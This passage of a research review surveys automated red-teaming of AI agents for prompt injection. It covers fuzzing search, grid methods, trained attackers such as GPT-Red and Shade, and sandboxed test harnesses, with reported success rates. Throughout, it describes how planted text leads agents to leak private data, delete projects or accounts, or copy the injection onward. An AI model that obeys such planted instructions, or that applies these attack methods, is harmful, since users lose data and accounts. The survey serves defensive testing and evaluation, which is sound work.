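These methods were first used to test chatbots. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one model write half a million questions for another, and 3.7% drew an offensive reply. They presented the method as a complement to manual testing. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, started from 77 human-written jailbreaks and searched for better ones. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, introduced the grid, which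 sorts attacks by features such as risk category and attack style. These systems looked for harmful or offensive answers to a user's own messages. Other researchers later adapted the search method to instructions planted in the content an agent reads.

### Rewriting without feedback

In this method, a language model writes reworded versions of a seed attack without running the target agent, which takes little compute. Simula's expansion of attacks for Workspace seems to work this way.

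However, nothing in this method pushes a variant to be better than its seed. Yu and colleagues tested a method of this kind for comparison by having a model rewrite the best human-written jailbreak five times. The rewritten versions did about as well as the human originals. They attribute this to the lack of feedback and the narrow range of rewriting. Against Meta's Llama 2 models, the rewritten versions succeeded on fewer than 20% of the test questions in five tries, while jailbreaks from the search succeeded on around 80% against the largest of those models.

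Rewriting is more useful when the seed attacks have already worked against the target. In Shi and colleagues' Linear Generation method, a model adapts attacks that succeeded against Gemini to new situations, and the team then tests the new versions on Gemini. Their other methods produced fewer than 20 attacks each in the main experiments, while Linear Generation could produce thousands in the same number of steps. They used it mainly to make training data, where volume matters most.

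### Search that keeps what works

The search methods borrow from fuzzing, a way of testing software that dates from 1990. A fuzzer feeds a program many altered inputs and checks for crashes. In the version for language models, the system picks an attack from a pool, has a model alter it, and runs the result against the target. The pool grows as the system scores each outcome and uses the score to decide what to alter next.

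The results depend heavily on how the system chooses which attack to vary next. Always choosing the best attack so far may produce many variants of the same original, while choosing at random wastes trials on weak attacks. Yu and colleagues compared these methods on a small Llama 2 model. The best human-written jailbreak worked on 20% of the questions. Random choice led to one that worked on 37%, and a method that balanced strong attacks against rarely chosen ones led to one that worked on 60%.

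They also measured how much the seeds matter, using the 46 of their 100 questions on which every human-written jailbreak had failed. Starting from the five best seeds, the search succeeded on all 46, after an average of 22 tries each. Starting only from seeds that had failed on every question, it succeeded on 21, after an average of 359 tries.

A search for attacks gets less feedback from an agent than from a chatbot. Often the only feedback is whether the agent carried out the attacker's action, so failures don't show which attack came closest. Researchers have tried to get more information from each trial. Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentVigil*, give an attack variant a higher score if it works in a scenario where every earlier attack failed. *VeriGrey* (2026) also uses the sequence of tools the agent called, which can show that a failed attack still changed the agent's behavior.

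### Filling a grid of categories

Samvelyan and colleagues used a grid with ten kinds of harm along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. Each cell holds one attack. The system chooses a cell, takes an attack from a different cell, and has a model rewrite it to fit the chosen cell's harm and style. If the new attack is too similar to the original, the system discards it. Otherwise, a judge model compares the target's reply to the new attack with its reply to the attack already in the cell, and the system keeps the attack that drew the more harmful reply.

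After 2,000 rounds, each grid held 100 attacks. About 92% of them worked against the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in the main test, and 98% against two other open models. These percentages cover only the attacks in the final grids, so they don't measure how many attempts failed during the 2,000 rounds.

The grid keeps the search from focusing on a single successful attack. Moving attacks between cells also helped, since a version that rewrote them only within their own cell did worse. Samvelyan and colleagues needed no seed attacks because a model wrote the first ones from the list of harms. *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later version, started from 100 existing prompts and kept several attacks in each cell.

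People still choose the rows and columns, so a kind of attack that nobody listed may never appear. The same can happen when one of Simula's trees is missing a branch.

| Family | What goes in | What comes out | Feedback from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Seed attacks | Reworded or adapted versions | None, or a final check that removes failures |
| Search | Seed attacks or a plain request | Attacks that suit the target | Success, failure or a finer score after each trial |
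| Grid | A list of categories, with or without seeds | One or more attacks for each combination | A comparison with the attack already in the cell |

### What search adds to good seeds

AgentVigil is a useful case because Wang and colleagues measured the seeds separately from the search. The seeds were attack templates they collected from their own ideas, online sources and earlier research. The templates had blanks for details such as the user's task and the attacker's goal, so each could be used in many scenarios.

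Tests of the system used two simulated environments. In AgentDojo, OpenAI's o3-mini acted as an assistant with tools such as email, a calendar and cloud storage, and the attacker might want the user's credit card details. In VWA-adv, GPT-4o did visual tasks on websites, where text on a page was meant to mislead it about an item or make it take a different action, such as adding something to the shopping cart.

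| Share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded | AgentDojo, o3-mini | VWA-adv, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own hand-written attacks | 38% | 36% |
| AgentVigil's seeds before the search | 63% | 54% |
| AgentVigil after the search | 71% | 70% |
| Hand-written attacks on new scenarios | 34% | 44% |
| AgentVigil's five best attacks on new scenarios | 65% | 59% |

Wang and colleagues describe the result as nearly double the success rate of the hand-written attacks. On AgentDojo, though, 25 of the 33 percentage points gained came from starting with better seeds, and only the rest came from the search. On VWA-adv, the seeds added 18 points and the search 16. The searches tried only about 30 variants on AgentDojo and 100 on VWA-adv, so longer ones might have added more. When the researchers started from AgentDojo's own attacks instead, progress stopped after about four rounds.

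The results on new scenarios suggest that the search found more than tricks for particular tasks, which is encouraging for testers. But each result is the share of scenarios in which at least one of five attacks worked, so a single attack would probably have succeeded less often.

The attacks transferred less reliably to other models. On new AgentDojo scenarios, attacks found against o3-mini succeeded 19% of the time against GPT-4o and 4% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the benchmark's hand-written attacks succeeded 25% and 8% of the time. In VWA-adv, AgentVigil's attacks succeeded more often than the hand-written ones against an early Gemini 2.0 model (67% to 50%) but less often against Claude (42% to 51%). Wang and colleagues suspect that Claude was more vulnerable to simpler attacks. Attacks expanded from seeds against one model may therefore be a poor test of another.

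Defenses also lowered the attacks' success rates. The search had run against unprotected agents, so its attacks were not adapted to any defense. In VWA-adv, the success rate of the five best attacks fell from 60% to about 30%, roughly the same as for the hand-written ones. On AgentDojo, it fell from 71% to between 12% and 49%, depending on the defense.

Wang and colleagues also planted one of their attacks in a customer review on a local copy of a shopping site. The user had asked the agent to find a screen protector and list certain reviewers, and the attack sent the agent to an address the researchers had chosen. They posted the review from an ordinary customer account, which is all a real attacker would need.

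The models in those tests are now old, but *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-use agents built on models from February and May 2026. Its seeds were 11 human-written principles for making planted text effective. For each case, a model chose a few principles and wrote an attack. When the attack failed, a model examined the record of the attempt and wrote a new principle, which the system could use in every later case.

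In each of the 50 cases, the agent read a forum thread while doing a job on a Linux machine, and the attacker controlled one comment. An attack succeeded only if the agent both did the damage, such as deleting a file, and finished the user's job. A program determined whether the attack had succeeded by checking the state of the machine. The system had up to ten attempts at each case.

Against Claude Opus 4.8, the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded in 4% of cases and the full system in 24%. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash, the rates were 0% and 28%. Part of this gap arises because the fixed attack used one unchanging text, while the full system had up to ten tailored attempts. Comparing the full system with a version that lacked the new principles is a fairer measure of what feedback adds, because both had the same limit of ten attempts. That version succeeded in 10% of cases against Opus 4.8 and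 8% against Gemini. The rates are imprecise because there were only 50 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the 24% result runs from about 14% to 37%.

The new principles also helped in new cases. Xiong and colleagues stopped the learning and gave the system one attempt at each of 50 cases built around a different job. Adding the new principles raised the success rate from 12% to 20% against Opus 4.8 and from 6% to 26% against Gemini. During learning, however, the system received the agent's actions and any reasoning the model returned to the application, which an outsider who plants a comment on a forum normally can't see.

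### Searching against a defended model

In May 2025, Shi and colleagues reported how well defenses for Gemini held up against adaptive attacks. They made these attacks mainly with three search methods, which Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes in plain language.

In Actor Critic, an attacking model proposes a planted text and revises it based on how likely the target is to obey. Beam Search starts with a plain request, adds random tokens and keeps those that make the target more likely to obey. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) has access only to the target's written output. It revises attacks in ordinary language and scores them by how close that output comes to the action the attacker wants.

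In the test, a simulated user mentions a passport number or other private information, then asks Gemini to summarize an email or calendar event. The planted text tries to make Gemini send the information to the attacker. In every setting, at least one of the three methods found a text that worked against Gemini 2.0 without defenses in more than 70% of new conversations.

The researchers then added eight defenses, one at a time. They tested each defense against attacks developed on the unprotected model, then ran the searches again with the defense in place. In 16 of the 24 combinations of method and defense, the adaptive attack from the new search did at least as well as the earlier one.

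In the other eight, adapting made the attack worse, but the defenses were not necessarily sound. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defended models gave the search a poor signal, so it failed to find attacks as good as the ones it already had. A team would have overrated these defenses if it had run only adaptive attacks, and others if it had run only the old ones.

A model trained on hand-written attacks may not resist unfamiliar ones, so Shi and colleagues at Google relied on machine-made attacks to train Gemini 2.5. They used the three search methods to produce seed attacks and Linear Generation to expand these into thousands. They then trained the model to answer the user's original request and ignore the planted one.

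On a large set of attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The results of new searches against Gemini 2.5 were much less reassuring. TAP still succeeded in 54% of conversations in the email test and 95% in the calendar test, whose tool the team had left out of training. Beam Search's success rates fell to 4% and 0%. Averaged over the three methods and two tests, the success rate fell by about 47 percentage points.

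So training on expanded attacks helped, but by much less than results on the old set suggested. The new searches also used the same three methods that had produced the training attacks. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much the training protects against other kinds of attack.

### The 58–74% failure rate for AI browsers

*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (Cohen, 2025) describes a search for attacks that runs inside a real browser. The system opens a malicious page in an isolated tab and checks whether the agent clicks a hidden link. It passes the result to a language model, which writes the next page. According to the abstract, all the AI browsers and extensions tested blocked simple attacks, but by the tenth round even the best performers failed in 58–74% of cases.

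The body of the paper does not support treating this as a measurement. The figures come from a table covering six unnamed products, and the caption describes the figures as "projected" and "illustrative". Cohen also writes that the test agent was an in-house simulation and that the results do not reflect any particular product's security. The simulated agent received a page's text and could take a few actions, such as clicking and scrolling.

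The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The introduction gives a formula for how quickly the attacks get better at evading defenses, which implies that about 50% would succeed by the third round, but the table lists between 0% and 8% for the six products at that point. In the paper's example data for the test agent, the strongest attack-writing model succeeded in 15 of 100 attempts, far below 58%.

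The study's design is still useful because a click on a hidden link is an unambiguous sign of success, and a real browser handles scripts and hidden text in ways that a plain text file can't reproduce. But the 58–74% range isn't a reliable estimate of the failure rate of real browsers.

### Where expansion fails

A variant can read well but lose the original attack's goal. Templates with a blank for the goal reduce this risk, because the model can rewrite the rest without touching the goal. But models do not always follow rewriting instructions. Yu and colleagues found that theirs often struggled to add new material inside a template.

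A successful attack may elicit a different kind of unsafe reply from the one intended. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore counted successes in two ways. One count included any unsafe reply, while the other included only unsafe replies in the attack's intended category. If an attack meant to elicit advice on fraud produced a violent rant instead, it would be included only in the first count.

An agent may also do only part of what the attacker wanted. Shi and colleagues often saw Gemini prepare the attacker's email but leave a placeholder where the private information should have gone. They could not tell whether such attacks were worth developing further. If a search rewards these partial successes, it may use many trials on attacks that never work, but it may discard its most promising attacks if it ignores them.

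Near-duplicates are a persistent problem, especially when a system rewards only success. In one experiment, Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies. It succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their new jailbreaks often shared expressions or structures, and that finding new patterns of attack remained difficult. Filters catch only some near-duplicates. Rainbow Teaming's filter compares each attack's wording with its parent's, so it could miss a close match elsewhere in the grid or an old technique in new words.

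The generating model may also refuse to write an attack. In the SIR experiments, openly destructive commands could trigger a safety filter that blocked generation. Such refusals can bias a test set by leaving out attacks the generator would not produce. A low success rate on that set is weak evidence of how the target would respond to the missing attacks.

Cost limits all the methods that use feedback, and most of that cost comes from running the target. Yu and colleagues used more than 300 million tokens of ChatGPT queries. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to develop a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but they tested the model directly rather than running an agent through a long task on a computer.

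Xiong and colleagues spent far more on testing attacks than on writing them. Writing an attack cost about $0.02. Running the agent through 50 cases once cost about $25 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $250 with Claude Opus 4.8, or roughly $0.50 and $5 per trial. At those prices, a team could write 10,000 variants for about $200, but trying each one once against Opus 4.8 would cost about $50,000.

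## Attackers trained on human attacks or by self-play

A search collects better attacks without changing the model that writes them. Developers can also train that model, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Perez and colleagues did this in 2022, but their attacker kept repeating itself. Companies have since trained attackers with far more computing power, and a good enough attacker might not need human-written seeds.

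### Shade

Shade is an automated attacker from Gray Swan, the firm behind the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Gray Swan trained it on a range of strategies, including techniques people used in the firm's public competitions, according to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, an AI company, commissioned a Shade test of Beam, its first openly released model. Gray Swan says on its website that it tests against attacks found by more than 23,000 researchers. Reflection gives no result for Shade trained without the competition techniques, so it is unclear how much those techniques contribute.

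To test Beam against planted instructions, Gray Swan collected 85 recorded runs of coding agents and personal assistants. In each run, Gray Swan chose a place that an outsider could realistically reach and that had room for text of any length. Shade wrote the text to plant there, and Beam took over the run from that point. The attack succeeded if Beam achieved the attacker's goal, which Gray Swan kept small enough to complete in one turn.

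Replaying a recording avoids running the whole task, but Reflection warns that it can produce unexpected behavior when the target is not the model that made the recording. Beam had to continue work it had not begun, from a point it might never have reached on its own.

Reflection also discloses that Gray Swan trained the injection attacker against Claude models. A model that resists Shade better than Claude does may be more robust, or it may just have weaknesses that Shade never learned to exploit. In the Arena, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models, so an attacker trained on Claude should still be useful against them. But its results are a poor basis for ranking models, and Reflection advises caution with such comparisons.

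Shade could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario in the evaluation. The evaluation also covered requests for harmful information. Single attempts to plant instructions rarely worked on Beam, but a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios. According to a summary by SuperAlign, Shade also produced the 78.6% success rate after 200 attempts that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6. With Anthropic's safeguards on, the rate was 57.1%.

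### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

The attacker that OpenAI described in December 2025 learned instead from its own successes and failures against the agent in the Atlas browser. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise the draft and try again several times.

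The record includes reasoning that OpenAI hides from its users. OpenAI sees access to this reasoning as an advantage over outside attackers, who have to guess why an attack failed. OpenAI's attacker may therefore also find weaknesses that an outsider with the same skill would miss.

In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across a malicious email in the inbox and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says the attacker could steer agents through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

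If a trained attacker regularly finds strategies that people have missed, human seeds matter much less. But OpenAI did not say how many new strategies its attacker found or how often they worked, so outsiders can't assess this promising claim. OpenAI did use the attacks to train a new version of the agent, which it released to all Atlas users.

### How GPT-Red learns

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, learns by self-play, in which the attacker and its targets train at the same time. As the targets learn to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models. In its paper, OpenAI contrasts GPT-Red with earlier trained attackers such as PISmith, which had narrower goals and fewer environments.

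Each round starts with an ordinary agent task, such as a web search or a coding job. The system picks a target model, a place to plant the attack text and a goal for GPT-Red, such as leaking private data or deleting a directory. GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original content at the chosen place. It can test drafts on the target a limited number of times before it submits a final attack. Sometimes it also receives the target's whole run, often with the probabilities the target assigned to each token.

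GPT-Red earns a reward if its final attack follows the rules and achieves the goal. The target earns a reward for ignoring the planted text and finishing the user's task. If the target didn't have to finish the task, it could learn to stay safe by doing nothing.

The rules are meant to limit GPT-Red to what a real attacker could do. It may change only a single tool result or a small set of unprotected files. For example, it can rewrite one search result or the body of one email, but not the search tool itself or the user's standing instructions to the agent. Programs and language models check each attack, and an attack that breaks the rules gets no reward. OpenAI looked at examples and considers these checks highly effective, but it gives no error rate.

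In early experiments with only one target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Attackers trained against targets that did not learn were also more likely to do this, and they did worse against unfamiliar models. To prevent this, OpenAI used many targets that resist different kinds of attack, so that no single strategy beats them all.

To see whether this worked, OpenAI trained an early version against nine fixed models and tried the attacks found on each model against the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the other models, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the attacker had tailored its strategies. This is rather indirect evidence of variety, since the same technique in new wording can also work on one model and fail on another. OpenAI bases its broader claim that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse on reading them, and the paper does not measure the range of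 techniques they cover.

OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red had less training on images and on attacks that take several turns. Both gaps matter for browser agents, which often work from screenshots and take many steps. GPT-Red's training did include screenshots in which it could change a limited area, such as a banner advertisement or a comment.

### GPT-Red against human attackers

OpenAI's best-known test of GPT-Red used an internal copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

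Some of that gap comes from access to the target. OpenAI also gave the task to GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. With a single attack and no chance to test it, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the average human entry. It did much better once it could query the target, and self-play training made GPT-Red better still.

It is also unclear what the 13% is a share of, but it is probably an average over individual human attacks. The announcement calls it a share of scenarios, while the paper calls the measure an average attack success rate. It is very unlikely to be the share of scenarios that all the entrants together broke, because in the original competition they broke 35% even against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model.

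If so, the comparison favors GPT-Red. During training, the system discards GPT-Red's test drafts and scores only the final attack. If OpenAI scored the comparison the same way, it compared the attack GPT-Red chose after practice with an average that includes people's weaker attempts. The human entrants also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack, which lowered their success rates. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-Red had to meet this requirement.

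GPT-5.1 was also an easy target for this kind of attacker, because it had not been trained against GPT-Red's predecessors. OpenAI began that training with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The result may not apply to agents that read screenshots, since OpenAI describes the competition data as attacks on agents that call tools.

GPT-Red outperformed GPT-5.5 in a fairer test, in which OpenAI gave both models the same tools and ten unfamiliar tasks. Each task involved getting a coding agent to leak data. The two models made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. OpenAI ran each model three times, so the result probably wasn't luck, although ten tasks is a small set.

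GPT-Red also attacked a working system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red had practiced on a simulation that closely mirrored the real system. Few outside attackers would have such a simulation.

### GPT-Red against GPT-5.6

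OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the copy of the Arena, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each model from GPT-5.3 onward and was below 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 84%, which OpenAI reports as a share of scenarios and measured on a different model.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the model, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the hostile text comes from the user. Planted instructions, the relevant threat for a browser agent, succeeded more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates from OpenAI's August update of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol's rate is about 75 times its rate for direct injections. These are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, so they do not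 give the odds that a real user will suffer an attack.

OpenAI also made some tests deliberately hard. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of certain GPT-Red attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some datasets and the whole area of agentic coding out of training. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. Low scores are expected on attacks chosen for their strength, and scoring errors may account for some of the failures. Even so, the results show how much a success rate depends on which attacks are tested.

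GPT-Red had finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks. In the Arena test, GPT-Red could try drafts on GPT-5.6 and revise them, so the attacks were adaptive, but it had never trained against that model. Google found that Gemini 2.5 resisted old attacks much better than attacks found by new searches, which is a reason to wait for a tougher test before judging GPT-5.6's resistance. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers.

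When OpenAI reran the competition's human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, none of them worked. The scoring system recorded one success, but a human check found that it was a mistake. A team that relied on those attacks would have missed the weaknesses that GPT-Red could still find. But the human attacks were at a disadvantage because their writers never got to revise them against GPT-5.6.

### Attackers that improve without training

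Most research groups lack the resources to train an attacker on the scale of GPT-Red. SIR improves without training a model, by adding new principles to its human-written ones after failed attacks. Besides newer models, Xiong and colleagues tested SIR on Claude Opus 4.6. Within ten attempts per case, it succeeded in 54% of 50 cases, compared with 16% for the benchmark's fixed attack. With only the human-written principles, it succeeded in 34%. On this model, the tailored use of the human-written principles and the addition of new ones therefore contributed about equally to the gain over the fixed attack.

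Some of what SIR learned also worked on other models. Xiong and colleagues took two principles it had learned from failures against Opus 4.6 and tried each one separately on two other agents. Depending on the principle, the success rate rose from 10% to 16% or 14% on Claude Opus 4.8, and from 8% to 18% or 12% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Those gains are only two to five extra cases out of 50, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

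SIR still relies heavily on human work. Its original principles drew partly on the strategies that entrants used in large competitions, including the Arena. The system needed only a short description of why those attacks worked, not their text.

In *Conartist*, Rong, Lu and colleagues (November 2026) describe a system that spreads an attack over several steps and revises it in response to the agent's behavior. They tested it on 576 cases in which an agent used tools for jobs such as handling email or managing files. Every method had up to three attempts at each case.

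| Target model | One direct planted instruction | Hand-written attack in several steps | Conartist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0% | 3.0% | 32.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 5.6% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 5.2% | 21.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 2.1% | 17.2% |

The column of zeros shows that a crude planted instruction now achieves little, even against models that other attacks can beat. The hand-written multi-step attacks also did badly, but the researchers wrote them as a baseline and did not revise them in response to the agent's behavior, so they don't show what a skilled person could do with the same feedback.

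Rong and colleagues also ran 24 cases in which the agent operated a desktop through screenshots. Conartist succeeded in 16 of them (66.7%) against Qwen3.5-Plus and four (16.7%) against Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 had an extra filter that checked new screenshots for planted instructions. The filter may have interfered with users' tasks, since the agent completed only 41.7% of them.

The percentages for SIR and Conartist are not comparable, even though both used forum cases from RedTeamCUA. SIR had ten attempts and Conartist had three, and they attacked different models. Xiong and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent also finishes the user's task, while Rong and colleagues measure task completion separately.

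### What people still supply

OpenAI describes no set of seed attacks for GPT-Red, and the results suggest that a company with enough computing power can do without one. However, GPT-5.5 had presumably already been trained on plenty of text about prompt injection before GPT-Red's training began, and GPT-Red's early attacks were crude commands of a kind that people have used for years.

People still decide what the attacker tries to do. In GPT-Red's training, each round comes with a goal and a place to plant the text, and OpenAI built the environments from tasks it already used to train its agents. Self-play makes the attacker better at pursuing these goals in these environments, but even a strong attacker will rarely test kinds of websites or harms that nobody included, so people have to notice what is missing.

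Humans also write the rules for what counts as a valid attack, which is harder than it looks. If the rules are too loose, the attacker wins in ways that no outsider could copy, and developers waste effort defending against them. Rules that are too strict exclude real attacks, as when GPT-Red limits the attacker to one tool result or a few files and so leaves out an attacker who controls several pages that the agent visits in turn.

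New attack ideas can now come from trained attackers as well as from people. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attacks in which the planted text imitates the target's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Ye and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness at about the same time.

GPT-Red later found planted text that gets an agent to copy it. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that in simulations the text got an agent both to carry out the attacker's task and to repeat the text in an outgoing email or a file, where another agent might read it. OpenAI's examples show one agent copying the text, not the text spreading from agent to agent, and the company saw no effects outside the simulations. It dates the discovery to June 2026.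 After people recognized why the behavior mattered, OpenAI made self-copying an explicit goal in GPT-Red's training.

OpenAI cautions that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses, and AI companies are still paying for human attacks. Gray Swan has held the Arena several more times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, and Reflection and other developers are sponsoring a three-week bounty for planted instructions that work on production agents. OpenAI also says that when it sees real attackers using a technique, it can add that technique to the process that tests Atlas.

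## Running the attacks in a sandbox and scoring them

Testers have to run each attack against the target agent and score the result, because the text alone doesn't show whether the attack works.

### A trial from start to finish

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automatically runs such trials on web agents. The operator supplies the user's task in plain language, any login details the agent needs, and a list of the attacker's goals. In one case, the agent has to find and answer a project's open issues (bug reports and requests) on a site that hosts software projects, and the attacker wants it to delete the project.

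The site is a working copy of Gitea, a real code-hosting program, and is part of a small artificial web called The Zoo. MUZZLE first runs the agent without an attack and records the pages the agent reads and its exchanges with the underlying model. It then plants an attack somewhere an ordinary user could write, such as a comment under an issue. The attacker can't alter the site's code or the agent.

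The agent then gets the same task again. It may ignore the comment, start the attacker's task but give up, or complete that task. A language model reads the record of the run and decides which of these happened. The operator can also add a scripted check, which in this case requests the project's page and looks for a "Not Found" error. If the attack failed, MUZZLE determines whether the agent saw the text, then tries a different place or different wording.

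Syros and colleagues timed one successful run, which took about 15 minutes in total. The agent's browsing took roughly a third of that, and starting and resetting the copied sites took slightly more. Judging the result took 14 seconds.

### Why the sites are copies

If an attack works, the agent actually deletes the project or sends the email. On a live site, this would damage real accounts, and the planted text could mislead any other agent that visited the page. Chrome's testers keep their malicious sites in a sandbox too.

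Copies also make trials repeatable. If an agent deletes a project, testers have to restore it before the next run, and a live site may change between runs for reasons unrelated to the attack.

A desktop is harder to isolate because it has a browser. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) builds on OSWorld, an existing test environment that runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset from a saved snapshot. OSWorld's browser could still reach the live web, so *RedTeamCUA* connects it to private copies of a forum, a file-sharing service and a chat program. An agent can then read a hostile forum comment and damage files on the desktop without affecting anything outside the sandbox.

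However, sealing each site off from the others would hide some attacks. In one of MUZZLE's tests, the user asked the agent to look through classified ads, and in two of five runs a planted reply got it to delete a table of orders from a database on another site. In another test, an agent handling issues on Gitea logged in to a forum with the user's stored password and deleted the user's account there in one of five runs.

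### What the 44 attacks are

Syros and colleagues report that MUZZLE found 44 distinct attacks across four web applications and ten attacker goals. The agents ran on three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B) and used two kinds of scaffold, the software that connects a model to a browser.

The paper's results cover 100 runs, five for each combination of goal, model and scaffold that the researchers tried. The agent took up the attacker's goal in 71 runs and achieved it in 44. Those 44 successes aren't necessarily 44 different techniques. In four of them, for example, the agent was running on the same model and stole login details from the same forum, though the wording of the attacks may differ. MUZZLE could also try several places and wordings within a run, so 44 out of 100 is a success rate per run rather than per attempt.

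In 27 runs, the agent started the attacker's task but did not finish it. On the forum, GPT-4.1 finished the attacker's task in all ten runs in which it started it. GPT-4o finished in seven of 12, and often returned to the user's task partway through, especially when the next action was irreversible.

The scaffold also mattered. Agent-E has separate components for planning and browsing, and the planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it couldn't detect that the browsing component was following the attacker's instructions. On Gitea, Agent-E finished seven of the nine attacks it began, compared with three of 11 for BrowserUse, which plans and browses with a single model. These numbers are small, and none of the agents had a dedicated defense against planted instructions.

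### Starting an attack and finishing it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark centered on the difference between starting an attacker's task and finishing it. It uses copies of GitLab (a code-hosting site) and of a forum like Reddit. The user gives the agent a simple task, such as commenting on an issue. A language model judges from the record of the agent's actions whether it abandoned that task for the attacker's, and a program checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

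Attacks got at least partway most often against an agent built on OpenAI's o1, in 86% of cases, but that agent completed the attacker's goal in only 17%. An agent built on GPT-4o mini left its task in 54% of cases but never completed the attacker's goal. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence", which is a poor defense to rely on because developers are working hard to make agents more competent.

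WASP's fixed attacks have become less effective over time. In tests for *Prismata* (2026), which presents a defense for web agents, one kind of WASP attack succeeded only once against an undefended agent, while the average success rate against undefended agents across all the paper's attack settings was 85.5%. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can post the comment WASP's user asks for without reading the issue description, which contains the attack. An attack may therefore fail only because the agent never read it.

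*ceLLMate* (2025) avoids weak attacks by testing browser safeguards without a model. It uses scripts to carry out WASP's 12 GitLab attacker goals directly, as a completely hijacked agent would, and checks whether the safeguards stop them. This is a demanding test of the safeguards, but it doesn't measure how easy the model is to hijack.

Syros and colleagues compared MUZZLE's attacks with WASP's fixed template on three sites, with ten runs on each. MUZZLE's attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs and WASP's template in 20%. The comparison probably overstates MUZZLE's advantage, because the researchers chose goals for which it had already found a working attack.

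### Combined web and desktop trials

RedTeamCUA's benchmark pairs nine user tasks, such as installing software by following advice on a forum, with 24 attacker goals. Each pair has four versions, because the user's request can be vague or detailed and the planted text can be plain language or code, which makes 864 cases in total. The attacker can write only where outsiders normally can, in a forum comment, a chat message or a shared file.

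In their main tests, Liao and colleagues used scripted steps to take the agent straight to the page with the planted text. They did this because GPT-4o often failed to find the page, and those runs couldn't show what it would do once it got there. Shade's replays of recorded runs also start partway through a task. A real agent has to reach the page by itself, so Liao and colleagues reran 50 cases from the beginning, choosing those in which attacks had succeeded most often. The attack success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet on these cases fell from 100% to 50%.

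They then went through the outcomes by hand and added newer models. Here are three of them:

| Outcome | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reached the planted text | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Ignored it | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Recognized it as an attack | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| Tried to obey but failed | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Attack succeeded | 25 of 50 | 38 of 46 | 25 of 50 |

The attacks succeeded 50% of the time against both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, but the other attacks failed for different reasons. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they failed mostly because the model got lost or made mistakes in the task. Opus 4.6 reached the planted text every time, and in half the cases it recognized the attack and carried on with the user's task. The success rate alone doesn't show this difference.

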